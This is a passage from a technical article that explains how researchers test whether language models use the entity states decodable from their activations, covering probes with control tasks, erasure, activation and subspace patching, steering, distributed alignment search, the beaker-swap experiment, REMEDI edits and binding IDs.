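# Testing whether language models use the entity states that can be decoded from them

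## Entity states, probes and ways of intervening on them

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next word of a text. Many texts describe things that change, such as a bowl that ingredients are added to or a character who leaves a room. Linguists call the ability to follow such changes entity tracking. An *entity state* is whatever is currently true of an entity in the text, such as its contents, location or owner. Researchers can decode many entity states, with some accuracy, from the numbers a model computes as it processes a text. This doesn't show that the model uses those numbers to predict the next word, so researchers test that by changing the numbers and observing the output.

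In a three-sentence story, a room contains a wooden chest, the only thing in the chest is an old key, and the player picks up the key. The chest is now empty, although this is never stated, and a fourth sentence in which the player takes an apple out of it would make no sense. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) used a very similar story to introduce the idea that a model trained on text alone might form a rough picture of the situation the text describes.

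Sensible continuations are some evidence that a model keeps track of the empty chest, but a model could also produce them from a shallow pattern, such as that stories seldom return to a container once someone has taken something out of it. Decoding "empty" from the model's activations is stronger evidence, but the activations could contain that information even if no later part of the network uses it. A more telling experiment is to keep the text the same, change the internal state from "empty" to "holds an apple", and check whether the player in the model's continuation now takes an apple from the chest.

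### Where a state could sit

Nearly all the models discussed here are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector of numbers for each. It revises these vectors in a stack of layers, a dozen in small models and many dozens in large ones. The vector at one token position and one layer is an *activation*. Each layer takes the activation at a position and adds something to it, and the running sum is the *residual stream*. Components called *attention heads* copy information from earlier token positions to later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a *logit* for every candidate next token, a raw score that it then turns into a probability.

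Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) point out in *CausalGym* that the residual stream is a bottleneck, so anything in the input that affects the output must be present at some token position in every layer. If the removal of the key affects what the model writes, every layer must therefore contain some trace of it, though not necessarily where a person would look. The information that the chest is empty could be at the word "chest", at the word "key" in the last sentence or at the final full stop, and its position could change from one layer to the next. An experimenter has to choose a position to test, and a failure there doesn't rule out the others.

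### The test tasks

Most of the experiments use one of four kinds of text. Alchemy describes seven beakers of coloured liquid, then gives human-written instructions to drain, pour or mix them. TextWorld generates text-based games with rooms, containers and locked doors, where some facts stay unknown until the player looks. Li and colleagues adapted both for next-word prediction.

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, designed the boxes task. A text lists the contents of seven numbered boxes, describes up to twelve operations that add, remove or move objects, and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 2 contains". If Box 2 held the apple and the book has moved there from Box 1, the correct completion names both. Kim and Schuster left out operations that empty a box in one word, so that no single word gives the answer away. Name-attribute lists are simpler.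 They pair a few people or things with one attribute each (Alice lives in Paris, Bob lives in Rome), never change the pairings, and ask about one of them. Much of the work on mechanisms used such static pairings. According to *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), nobody had yet worked out the mechanism for state changes outside toy models.

In 2023, only the GPT-3.5 models, which had trained on a great deal of code, showed non-trivial entity tracking on the boxes task. That result now seems to reflect the task as much as the models. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, argue that the boxes format is more like executing a program than reading. They wrote short, readable stories about objects that move between places, and tested 48 people on the same material. A model with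 410 million parameters matched the human readers, who averaged between 75% and 79%, and two models of about 70 billion parameters scored close to the maximum however complicated the stories became. So ordinary models do track entities, at least in their answers, but how they do it is still an open question.

### Probes and their controls

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations while the model stays frozen. To train one to predict whether the chest is empty, an experimenter writes a few thousand stories, half of which leave the chest empty, runs the model on each and saves the activation h at, say, the word "chest" in layer 10. A linear probe computes w·h + c, a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation plus a constant, and predicts "empty" when the result is positive. The experimenter fits w and c on most of the stories and tests the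 probe on the rest. The weights w give a direction in activation space along which the two kinds of story differ, and many interventions use this direction.

Li and colleagues trained linear probes on two encoder-decoder transformers, BART and T5. In Alchemy, the probes predicted the colour and amount in each beaker after each instruction, and were correct for 75.0% of beakers with BART and 75.5% with T5. In TextWorld, they predicted every tested fact correctly for 95.2% of entities with BART and 96.9% with T5.

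Those figures mean little without baselines. Each Alchemy instruction touches at most two of the seven beakers, so a baseline that always answers "nothing changed" is right 62.7% of the time. A probe on an untrained model with the same architecture and random weights reached 64.9%. In TextWorld, the strongest baseline ignored the model and guessed each entity's most common final state, which was right for 81.8% of entities. The real probes therefore beat the strongest baselines by ten to fifteen points, which is much less impressive than 75% or 97% accuracy seems on its own.

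Kim and Schuster then looked at where the Alchemy successes came from. Besides the 62.7% of beaker states that had not changed, another 24.9% were beakers that started with liquid and ended empty, which can be predicted from an instruction like "drain the fourth beaker" without knowing what the beaker held. Only the remaining 12.4% of cases require tracking, and the probe scored 3.1% on these, compared with 86.8% on the rest. Kim and Schuster did not conclude that the models lacked the ability, since the set-up might have been at fault, and Li and colleagues had separate evidence from swapping beaker encodings between runs. But the headline accuracy was nearly useless as evidence of tracking, and only a breakdown by type of case could show this.

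A different worry is that the probe does the work itself. Given enough capacity and training data, a classifier can learn almost any labelling of its inputs, including one the model never computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a measure of this. Give every word in the vocabulary a random label, keep that label fixed wherever the word occurs, and train the same kind of probe to predict it. Nothing about language can help, so the probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their labels. The difference between the two scores is the probe's *selectivity*:

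selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes look equal on real-task accuracy alone. The choice of layer also depends on the measure. In the language model that Hewitt and Liang studied, the first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second but clearly lower selectivity.

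The formula is still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, presents it as the standard answer to inflated probe scores, and Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, define decodability as selectivity. Researchers now fit the control to the particular shortcut they suspect a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predict whether patching in a state from a written chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat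 the shuffled version. For the chest, the equivalent would be to shuffle the labels "empty" and "not empty" among stories that use the same verbs in the same order.

Such controls reduce the problem of correlated properties but seldom eliminate it. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that actually detects word identity, because most words belong to only one category. Similarly, a probe meant to detect that a chest is empty could instead be detecting that somebody has just taken something. Below, calling a state *decodable* means only that a probe can predict it from the activations more accurately than the baselines do.

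### Present or used

A probe that passes every control shows that the information is in the activation, but not that the model uses it. The experimenter supplies the labels and fits the probe's weights without using the model's own output. An activation has hundreds or thousands of entries, and later layers respond to some combinations of them and ignore others. A fact about the chest can be present as a by-product of something else, in a combination that later layers ignore.

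Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, gave an early and clear statement of the problem, along with a way to test it. If a model uses a property for a task, then removing the property from its activations should make it worse at the task. If removal does no harm, a high probe score is no reason to think the property matters. The removal is what later work calls *erasure*. Stack the weights of a trained probe into a matrix W, with one row for each direction the probe reads. The part of an activation that the probe cannot see is its projection onto the null space of W:

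h becomes (I − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W) h

Removing a single direction w of length one from an activation h gives h − (w·h)w. Doing this once is rarely enough, because a new probe can usually still decode the property from the projected activations. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on those activations, removed its directions too, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label.

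In tests on BERT, a model that predicts words from the context on both sides, accuracy at the last layer was 94.0% when the word itself was left visible in the input. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, against 59% for guessing. Erasing that information required removing 36 directions from BERT's representations, and BERT's accuracy rose to 94.2%. Erasing coarse part-of-speech information required removing 264 directions, and accuracy fell to 61.9%. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage done by erasure.

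Deleting directions harms performance whatever information they carry, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted equal numbers of random directions. Accuracy was 61.9% after deleting the 264 part-of-speech directions and 89.7% after deleting 264 random ones, a convincing difference. For grammatical dependency labels, the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions. Accuracy fell to 7%, but deleting as many random directions lowered it to 12%, so it is hard to attribute much of the drop to dependency labels in particular. The phrase-boundary result covers only the last layer, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

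Many later studies deleted only the one direction their probe had found, without repeating the removal. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this can leave the information in place. In small networks that had learned tasks such as tracking the depth of nested brackets, a new probe trained after the deletion recovered the old accuracy in every case. For brackets in a transformer, probe accuracy was 1.000 both before and after the deletion, although the model lost close to a third of its own accuracy. The deletion had disturbed one of several formats in which the network held the information. With repeated removal, two pretrained models lost 0.71 and 0.89 of their relative accuracy, compared with less than 0.03 when random subspaces of the same size were removed. Erasure experiments therefore need to check that a probe refitted after the deletion fails, and that a random deletion of equal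 dimension does much less harm to the model.

The difference between what a probe reads and what a model uses also appears among individual features. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a small set of active features. Some features mattered both to the probe and to the model's output, and others only to the probe. Removing the shared features flipped the model's output substantially more often than removing the same number of probe-only or random features.

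### Copying and adding

Erasure removes information, so it cannot show that a different state would have produced a different answer. To answer the question about the chest and the apple, the experimenter has to insert a different state.

The simplest way is to copy it from another run of the same model. In the *base run* the player picks up the key, and the chest is empty. In the *source run* the text is the same except that the player picks up a lamp from the table, and the key stays in the chest. The experimenter runs the source text and saves the activation h_s at a chosen place, perhaps the word "chest" at layer 10. Then the experimenter starts the base run, stops at the same place, swaps its activation h_b for h_s and lets the model carry on:

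h_b becomes h_s

This is *activation patching*, specifically *whole-state patching*, because it replaces the full activation at a site. If the model completes "Inside the chest there is" with "nothing" in the base run and with "a key" after the patch, that site carries something the answer depends on. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, stress that whole-state patching involves no learning and so transfers only what the network computed. They compare every more sophisticated method against it. Whole-state patching has two limits. Patching all token positions of a layer always reproduces the source run's answer exactly, since everything downstream depends on them, so the result is informative only when the patch covers part of a layer. The patch also carries over whatever else differs at that site, including any trace of the lamp.

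*Subspace patching* copies less. Let the columns of a matrix P be directions of length one at right angles to each other. Then

h_b becomes h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b)

The term in brackets is the full difference between the runs, and PPᵀ keeps only the part that lies along the chosen directions. The rest of the activation keeps its value from the base run. With one direction d, the formula is h_b + (d·(h_s − h_b))d. Arora and colleagues used this kind of patching to compare several sources for d, including the weights of a linear probe and the difference between the average activations of two classes. Patching along the probe's own direction is the most direct test of whether the model uses the information that the probe decodes.

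*Steering* needs no source run. The experimenter adds a fixed vector v to the activation:

h becomes h + v

The vector v is often a multiple of a probe's weights, and *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites several successes with directions that were first trained as probes. However, the experimenter chooses the multiple, and the resulting activations can fall outside the range the model normally produces. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which applies both probes and steering to story events, distinguishes what can be decoded from what steering changes because of doubts about how faithful and selective steering effects are.

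### Searching for the right subspace

These interventions need a suitable direction to patch. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023), looks for one by training on the effect of the patch itself. The experimenter writes a simple algorithm that could solve the task, with an intermediate variable such as "contents of the chest". For each pair of base and source texts, the algorithm gives the answer that should result if only that variable took its value from the source text. DAS starts with a random rotation of the activation space, patches the first few rotated coordinates, compares the model's answer with the algorithm's, and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent. The model's weights stay fixed, and the final score comes from new pairs.

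A rotation is needed because a variable may not line up with individual neurons. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that computes "p and q" from inputs of 0 or 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each neuron mixes both, and the network outputs "true" when the neurons sum to more than 1.8. Suppose the base input is p = 0, q = 1 and the source input is p = 1, q = 1. If the first neuron stood for p, copying its value from the source run into the base run should change the output to "true". But the sum after the copy is about 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays "false". Rotating the two neurons back by 20 degrees recovers p as the first coordinate, and copying that coordinate does change the output to "true". *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching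 in a transformed basis, with a leftover subspace for activity that has no bearing on the hypothesis.

A subspace can behave like the variable without encoding it. In a second experiment, on a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, Geiger and colleagues found a subspace that behaved perfectly as "this word implies that word". But it split almost perfectly into two parts, each encoding the identity of one word, and neither encoded the relation between them. Similarly, a subspace for "the chest is empty" might encode "the key was in the chest" and "the player has the key", from which the model later computes that the chest is empty.

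### Scores and what to compare them with

Three scores are commonly used to measure a patch's effect. The simplest is the share of runs in which the patch flips the answer. The *logit difference*, the logit of the source answer minus that of the base answer, can also register a shift when the top answer doesn't change. Arora and colleagues use the change in this difference, which they call the log odds-ratio, where zero means no effect. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of patched runs whose output matches what the hypothesised variable predicts. Unlike the logit difference, it applies a threshold, so a patch that barely changes the answer scores the same as one that far overshoots. Its floor also depends on the pairs of base and source inputs. If the two inputs already have the same state in half the pairs, a patch that does nothing scores 50%.

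Steering with v should be compared with steering with a random vector of the same length, and subspace patching with patching along a random direction. The better subspace patching experiments also report the effect of patching the whole state at the same site. In the largest model that Arora and colleagues tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, a random direction had an average log odds-ratio of 0.01, a probe's direction 3.42 and a DAS direction 9.95. But DAS is trained to produce the desired answer, so it needs a stricter test. Following Hewitt and Liang, Arora and colleagues also trained each method to produce an arbitrary pairing of inputs and outputs. After they adjusted for success on this arbitrary task, the score for DAS fell to 2.48, while the probe's was 3.79. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks. It gained nothing in small networks, but its score rose when the hidden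 layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input.

Every experiment that inserts a patch or vector should include a control to check that the model's unrelated answers stay the same. If changing the chest's state from "empty" to "holds an apple" also changes what the model writes about the colour of the door, the intervention has changed more than the state of the chest.

### A model with two numbers

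A model small enough to check by hand shows how these operations can disagree. Its whole activation is a pair of numbers (a, b), both +1 if the box holds the apple and −1 if it does not. Jiang uses the same kind of doubled variable to explain why erasing one direction can fail. The model's output is 3a, where a positive number means "apple" and a negative one means "no apple". A probe on either a or b is right every time. The box has no apple in the base run and has one in the source run.

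| Operation on the base run | Activation afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, −1) | −3 |
| Whole-state patching | (+1, +1) | +3 |
| Subspace patching along b | (−1, +1) | −3 |
| Subspace patching along a | (+1, −1) | +3 |
| Steering: add 2 to b | (−1, +1) | −3 |
| Steering: add 10 to a | (+9, −1) | +27 |
| Erasing b | (−1, 0) | −3 |
| Erasing a | (0, −1) | 0 |

The probe decodes the apple from b without error, but the model doesn't use b. Patching b leaves the output unchanged, while patching a changes it from −3 to +3. Erasing a ruins the output, but a new probe would still decode the apple from b without error, so it would be false to say that the model failed because the information was gone. Adding 10 to a produces an output nine times larger than any the model gives without intervention.

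A probe trained on both numbers would most likely weight them equally, so its direction would lie along the diagonal between a and b. Patching along that diagonal changes both numbers and gives +3, so a successful patch does not show that a is the number that matters. If DAS is trained to maximize the output, it finds a direction between a and the diagonal and reaches about 4.2, more than patching the whole state gives. Tanyel and Ayvaz report excesses of this kind in real models and attribute most of them to the training objective.

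### Four claims

When someone writes that a model "represents" the empty chest, they may have any of four things in mind, each stronger than the one before:

1. The state is decodable.
2. The place where it is decoded matters to the output.
3. The decoded direction itself matters to the output.
4. The model's ordinary computation runs through it.

A probe with proper controls supports decodability and nothing beyond it. No amount of extra accuracy changes that, as b shows.

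Whole-state patching can show that a site matters, but not that the decoded state is the reason, because the patch also replaces everything else at that site. In the two-number model, patching succeeds whether the experimenter's probe decodes a or b.

To show that a probe's direction matters, the experimenter has to change only that direction. Subspace patching along the probe's weights is the best test because the new value comes from a real run of the model. Steering gives weaker support because the experimenter chooses the size of the change. Erasure can also show that the model does worse without the information, provided that a refitted probe fails to recover it and that random deletion has little effect. A direction found by DAS can support the claim too, but only for that direction, which may differ from the probe's. The information counts as *used* on a stated task when one of these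 interventions changes the output on that task in the matching way.

No single operation establishes that the model's ordinary computation uses the state. Suppose the small model has a third number, c, which is zero in every normal run, and its output is 3a + 5c. A probe that reads b + c is perfect, since c adds nothing. Patching along that direction changes the activation to (−1, 0, +1) and the output to +2, which flips the answer from "no apple" to "apple". The direction is decodable and moves the output, yet in normal runs the model ignores b, and c carries no information. A real network has no such simple formula to check, so the experimenter needs several kinds of evidence: patches that stay within the range of normal activations, effects no larger than whole-state patching gives at the same site, worse performance when the information is erased, and a trace of which later components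 read the state. Researchers obtain the trace with *path patching*, which patches only the influence of one component on another. The aim is to recover the *circuit*, the small set of components that produces most of the behavior.

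## Replacing an entity's encoded state in a written procedure

In 2021, Li and colleagues ran the first experiment that changed an entity's state inside a language model and checked whether the model's next sentence changed to match. They used BART and T5, with 139 million and 220 million parameters, and trained both further on Alchemy, the task about beakers of coloured liquid. In each model, an encoder computes an activation for every input token, and a decoder writes the next instruction from those activations. The experiment depends on each token's activation being able to reflect later words as well as earlier ones. If a text opens with "the second beaker has 2 red" and that beaker is later drained, the activations at the opening words can already reflect the draining.

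### Reading the state first

To know which activations to replace, Li and colleagues first had to find the state. Their probe judges one fact at a time, such as "the second beaker has 2 red", and has three parts. A *proposition embedder* runs that sentence through the same encoder and averages the activations into a vector e. A *localizer* chooses where in the text to look. For a beaker, it averages the activations at the eight tokens of the beaker's opening description into a vector h. A *classifier* then computes a score for each possible content of the beaker and picks the highest:

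score = e · (Wh + c)

Training adjusts only the matrix W and the vector c. In TextWorld, a text-based game, the localizer averages over every mention of an entity, and the classifier labels each fact true, false or unknown.

This probe got about 75% of individual beakers right, against a baseline of 62.7%. It got all seven beakers right at once 14.3% of the time with T5 and 7.6% with BART. In TextWorld, it got every fact about a situation right 53.8% of the time with T5 and 48.7% with BART. The simple baselines scored 0% on whole states in Alchemy and at most 9.7% in TextWorld, so the probe was reading some information from the models. Most of that information came from general pretraining. The probe still got 74.1% of beakers right using T5 without any Alchemy training, but at most 62.8% using networks trained only on Alchemy.

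The TextWorld figures are somewhat weaker evidence than they appear. Kim and Schuster point out that some of the tested facts never vary. For example, the chest of drawers is in the bedroom in every game. By their count, always giving the most common answer from the training data is right 88.5% of the time.

The errors in Alchemy were also uneven. With BART, the probe was wrong about 13.3% of the beakers that no instruction had changed and 44.6% of the beakers that an instruction had changed. Some of these errors may come from the probe rather than from BART. When Li and colleagues trained a full decoder to write out the state from the same activations, it got 53.5% of whole states right, which suggests that BART encodes some of the state in a form that no linear probe can read. But a decoder that powerful could also be doing some of the tracking itself.

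The two tasks differed most in where the probe worked. In Alchemy, it worked best when it read a beaker's state from that beaker's own opening description, particularly from the colour word. When it read from other beakers' descriptions, it barely beat guessing the most common state. In TextWorld, reading an entity's state from mentions of a different, randomly chosen entity lowered the probe's score by only one to three points. Alchemy is therefore the better task for a swap, because replacing a single entity's activations in TextWorld would leave much of the information in place elsewhere.

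### The swap

The intervention takes four steps:

1. Write two texts with the same opening description of the beakers. End the first with an instruction that drains all the liquid from beaker 1, and the second with one that drains all the liquid from beaker 2.
2. Run the encoder on both texts and save the activations.
3. In the activations of the first text, replace those at the opening description of beaker 2 with the ones from the second text.
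4. Let the decoder write the next instruction from this mixture.

The first text is the base run, in which beaker 2 still holds its liquid. If the replaced activations carry the current state of beaker 2, the decoder should treat both beakers as empty. Nobody can drain, pour or mix an empty beaker, so an instruction to do any of these to either beaker counts as a failure.

| Model | Activations given to the decoder | Fits text 1 (beaker 1 empty) | Fits text 2 (beaker 2 empty) | Fits both |
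|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Text 1 | 93.0% | 40.8% | 37.9% |
| T5 | Text 2 | 37.9% | 87.2% | 29.1% |
| T5 | Mixture | 86.8% | 84.5% | 75.4% |
| BART | Text 1 | 96.2% | 21.6% | 20.4% |
| BART | Text 2 | 24.1% | 87.7% | 16.1% |
| BART | Mixture | 86.7% | 64.8% | 57.7% |

The main result, in the last column, is that the swap raises the share of instructions that fit both texts from 37.9% to 75.4% for T5 and from 20.4% to 57.7% for BART. The share is well above zero even without the swap because an instruction about a third beaker fits both texts whatever the model has encoded. The swap disturbs the encoded state of beaker 1 fairly little, since T5's instructions still fit the first text 86.8% of the time.

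Even 75.4% is better than it looks, because the models also make mistakes on ordinary text. T5's instructions are consistent with the emptied beaker 93.0% of the time in one text and 87.2% in the other. If those mistakes were independent, we would expect about 81% of its instructions to be consistent with both. The same calculation gives about 84% for BART. T5 comes close to its expected rate, while BART falls well short.

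The test is a good one because both texts have the same words, "the second beaker has 2 red", at the swapped positions. The swap therefore cannot bring in a new word, and the instruction to drain beaker 2 stays in the second text. The swapped activations differ only in what the encoder added to them from the rest of the text, which differs only in the final instruction. A decoder that relied on the surface wording of the opening description would keep using beaker 2 as before.

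### Limits of the beaker experiment

The swap replaces the whole state at eight tokens, so it shows that the states at those tokens affect the output, but not that the model uses the direction the probe found.

Kim and Schuster raise a more damaging objection. The instruction in the second text is always to drain a beaker completely, so the swapped activations might carry only a trace of the word "drain". A decoder could then pass the test by avoiding any beaker with that trace, without any record of how much liquid is left. Kim and Schuster propose repeating the swap with instructions that don't give away the final state. For example, if beaker 2 starts with 2 units and someone pours in 1 more, the decoder should treat draining 3 units from it as possible after the swap, even though no single word in the instruction gives that total.

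The decoder might also avoid beaker 2 simply because mixing activations from two runs spoils the beaker's description. A useful control would be to take the replacement from a text that drains beaker 3 instead. Beaker 2 is still full in that text, so the swap should change nothing.

In a later lecture, *Language Models as World Models* (2024), Andreas, one of the three authors, called the swap a "very crude" version of the experiment. He thought an entity's activations probably hold mostly the latest things the text has said about it, together with their implications. That would be more than a trace of the word "drain" but less than a full account of the beaker's contents. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) similarly calls the swap "tentative evidence".

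Li and colleagues also ran the swap on easier text than they used for their main probing results. They used computer-generated Alchemy text, and a model trained on such text, so that they could check the instructions automatically. With BART, the probe got 88.2% of beakers and 35.9% of whole states right on this text, compared with 75.0% and 7.6% on the human-written instructions. They did not try the swap on TextWorld.

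A test of the same BART set-up gave a much worse result. In *Baked-in State Probing*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2022) built 100 Alchemy cases for which they knew every instruction that could be carried out, and checked whether the model's most probable next instruction was one of them. It was in 48% of cases, compared with about 46% expected from picking at random. They concluded that BART either fails to track the state or fails to use it. In the swap experiment, unpatched BART's next instruction was consistent with its text 96.2% of the time. The difference may be due to the material, since the swap texts contain a single instruction, always of the same form. The safest conclusion is that BART uses the information that a beaker is empty in simple generated text. The results don't justify assuming the same for longer, human-written procedures.

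Li and colleagues left open whether a model's mistakes in writing come from mistakes in its encoded state. A model that writes about draining an empty beaker may have encoded the beaker as full, or may have encoded it correctly and not used that information. Li's thesis, *Measuring and Manipulating State Representations in Neural Language Models* (2023), describes a procedure for telling these two kinds of error apart. Some indirect evidence points to the encoding. In *Language Modeling with Latent Situations*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2022) gave BART an extra task that trained its encoder to produce activations from which a second decoder could write out the state. With 500 annotated states, this cut incoherent continuations in TextWorld by 4%. The extra task trained the encoder but not the original decoder, so at least some of the errors probably came from poor encodings.

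### From encoders to GPT-style models

Most language models since then have no separate encoder, and the activations at each token depend only on that token and earlier ones. In such a model, the activations at "the second beaker has 2 red" are the same regardless of the later text, so swapping them between the two beaker texts would change nothing. If the model keeps an updated state, it must be encoded at a later token.

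One candidate place to replace an entity's encoded state is the full stop at the end of each sentence. In *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, Liu (2026) probed full stops in Qwen2.5-7B, using stories in which people carry objects between rooms. A linear probe for the objects' locations was right only 42.0% of the time. A more elaborate decoder, which reached 98.1%, predicts where each person is and who holds each object, learns how these change from sentence to sentence, and then applies a fixed rule that a held object is wherever its holder is. Without the learned changes, this kind of decoder reached only 46.2%, so much of the tracking happens in the decoder. The full stops evidently carry enough information about each event for an outside program to work out the locations. Liu's experiments only decode, so they don't show whether Qwen also works out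 the locations from this information.

### Adding an attribute with REMEDI

An experimenter can also edit the latest mention of the entity. Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, developed a method for this called REMEDI. Given an entity such as "John" and a described attribute such as "plays the oboe", REMEDI changes the activation at one token in one layer:

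h_entity becomes h_entity + W h_attr + b

Here h_attr is the average of the model's activations over the words that describe the attribute. Training sets the matrix W and the vector b, while the language model stays frozen. For the text "John went to work at", training adjusts W and b so that the edit makes "the concert hall" more probable. A penalty discourages changes to the model's predictions for the words between the entity and the answer. When the model already assigns a high probability to another answer for the entity, an additional term in the training objective makes that answer less probable.

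Hernandez and colleagues designed REMEDI to learn edit directions from their effect on the model's output, rather than take them from an ordinary probe's weights, because the model may not use the information a probe decodes. Distributed alignment search also learns directions from their effect on the output, and both methods can therefore find directions that play no part in the model's normal runs.

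The main test of information given in the text uses real biographies. GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, gets one sentence about a person identified only by first name, followed by a prompt such as "Anita has the occupation of". It has to rank the correct occupation first out of 28. GPT-J often failed to use the sentence. For example, it predicted that Anita was a nurse after a sentence about her law office.

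| Model | Biography in the text, no edit | Biography in the text, with REMEDI | Name only, no edit | Name only, with REMEDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 55% | 71% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama-2-13b | 71% | 72% | 4% | 64% |

When the biography is in the text, REMEDI builds its vector from the sentence GPT-J has just read, so the edit adds no new facts about Anita. The results without the biography are more striking, because the text then contains only a name, and editing a single activation makes the model name the right occupation about two thirds of the time. This is good evidence that later layers take a person's occupation from this position when it is encoded there.

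This result is weaker evidence about what the model does without the edit. Hernandez and colleagues trained W and b on 5,000 people with known occupations, so W, rather than GPT-J, may perform part of the step from "law office" to "attorney". In the larger Llama-2-13b, which makes better use of the biography without the edit, the edit improved performance by only one point.

Another test checks whether the edit does more than make one word more likely. Hernandez and colleagues added features to common nouns, such as "is made of metal" to "olive", and measured the probability of other features. Features that tend to accompany the added one, such as being shiny for something made of metal, rose by 7.1 percentage points on average, compared with 0.4 points when the text simply stated the new feature. Unrelated features rose by 0.2 points. The edit therefore has some of the right consequences,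 but it also has some wrong ones. In his lecture, Andreas described a fork edited to be "used for chopping wood", which became more likely to have a handle and to be dangerous but also gained a property that seemed to come from the association with trees.

REMEDI can also be used to probe an unedited model. The experimenter checks whether the entity's activation is closer to the vector for the attribute in the text or to the vector for a rival attribute, and predicts that the model will ignore the text if the rival is closer. These predictions should be good if the model ordinarily uses these directions, but they were poor, though better than chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, REMEDI scored 0.24 with GPT-J and 0.07 with Llama-2-13b, while a classifier trained directly on GPT-J's errors scored 0.93. The directions that change the answer are therefore only a small part of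 what determines it when the model is unedited.

### Later edits

REMEDI inserts lasting attributes, such as an occupation. Like much of the work that followed, it also edits knowledge that a model learned in training. On CounterFact, a collection of false facts to insert, REMEDI made the new fact more probable than the old one 98.2% of the time, compared with 80.2% when the new fact was stated in the text. The edit can also change other facts. After Hernandez and colleagues made the mathematician Leonhard Euler an opera composer, GPT-J's output gave his birthplace as Venice. Andreas added that edits to stored facts have to be quite large, probably because they must also overcome what the model would otherwise recall.

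To replace a stored fact, *SAKE* (2025) collects the activations that the model produces when a preceding text states the new fact, then steers the model towards them when that text is absent. Edits of stored facts can fail completely. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), an edit meant to move Tokyo from Japan to France could leave "Japan" as the top answer, and in 86.2% of the 2,635 failed changes the top answer was the same before and after. Such failures are hard to interpret because the model may store the fact elsewhere or the edit may be too weak.

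*iLens* (2026) describes a way to edit a token in context without training a matrix on thousands of examples. The method first isolates the path from the chosen token to the end of the text, cutting out everything before the token, and uses gradients along this path to find a change that adds or suppresses a concept. It then puts the edited activation back into the ordinary run with the full text. Testing the edit there is a sensible precaution, since an edit that works only in isolation is weak evidence about the model's normal computation.

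*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* reports the closest successor to the beaker swap. It edits what CodeLlama-13B, a model trained largely on code, encodes about objects put into and taken out of boxes. For removals, editing the activation at the object's name changes the answer, but editing it at the box's number does not. The beaker swap would suggest the opposite, because there the container's own description held the state. An experimenter therefore also has to find out how a model links an object to its box.

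## Swapping the tags that bind entities to attributes

Linking objects to boxes is one case of a more general problem, which arises even when the text describes no changes. Suppose a text says that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, and a model must then say which city Bob lives in. To answer "Bangkok", it has to link each person to the right country. A record of the people and places mentioned isn't enough, because it would be the same if the countries were exchanged. Psychologists call this linking problem the *binding problem*. The pairing is made up for this text, so the model can't have learned it in training, and the pairing must be somewhere in the activations.

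### A content vector plus a tag

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model marks both members of a pair with a shared tag, which they call a *binding ID*. The activation at each name or country is then a sum of two vectors:

entity activation = f_E(entity) + b_E(k)

attribute activation = f_A(attribute) + b_A(k)

The content vector f depends only on the word, and the tag b depends only on the number k of the pair, counting from 0. Alice and France have tag 0, and Bob and Thailand have tag 1. The tag vectors on a name and its country can differ, as long as later layers can match them. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the attribute whose tag matches Bob's.

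Two predictions follow. Feng and Steinhardt call the first *factorizability*. If the activation at "France" contains nothing relevant except its content and tag 0, an experimenter can replace it with the activation at any country that came first in its own text. Suppose a source text begins with Carol, who lives in the capital of Italy. The activation at "Italy" is f_A(Italy) + b_A(0), so its tag matches Alice's. After the patch, the model should answer "Rome" for Alice and still answer "Bangkok" for Bob. The second prediction is *position independence*. Because the tags link people to countries, exchanging the positions of the two countries' activations should not change the answers.

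Feng and Steinhardt tested both on LLaMA-30B, patching all layers of a token position at once. Patching the country changed the answer for the person paired with it and did not change the other person's answer. When they patched both the name and the country, the model gave the new country's capital for the new name. When asked about the old name, it spread its probability about evenly over the candidates. In all these tests, they froze the activations at later words in the text, so that a patch at "France" could not work by changing how the model processed Bob's sentence.

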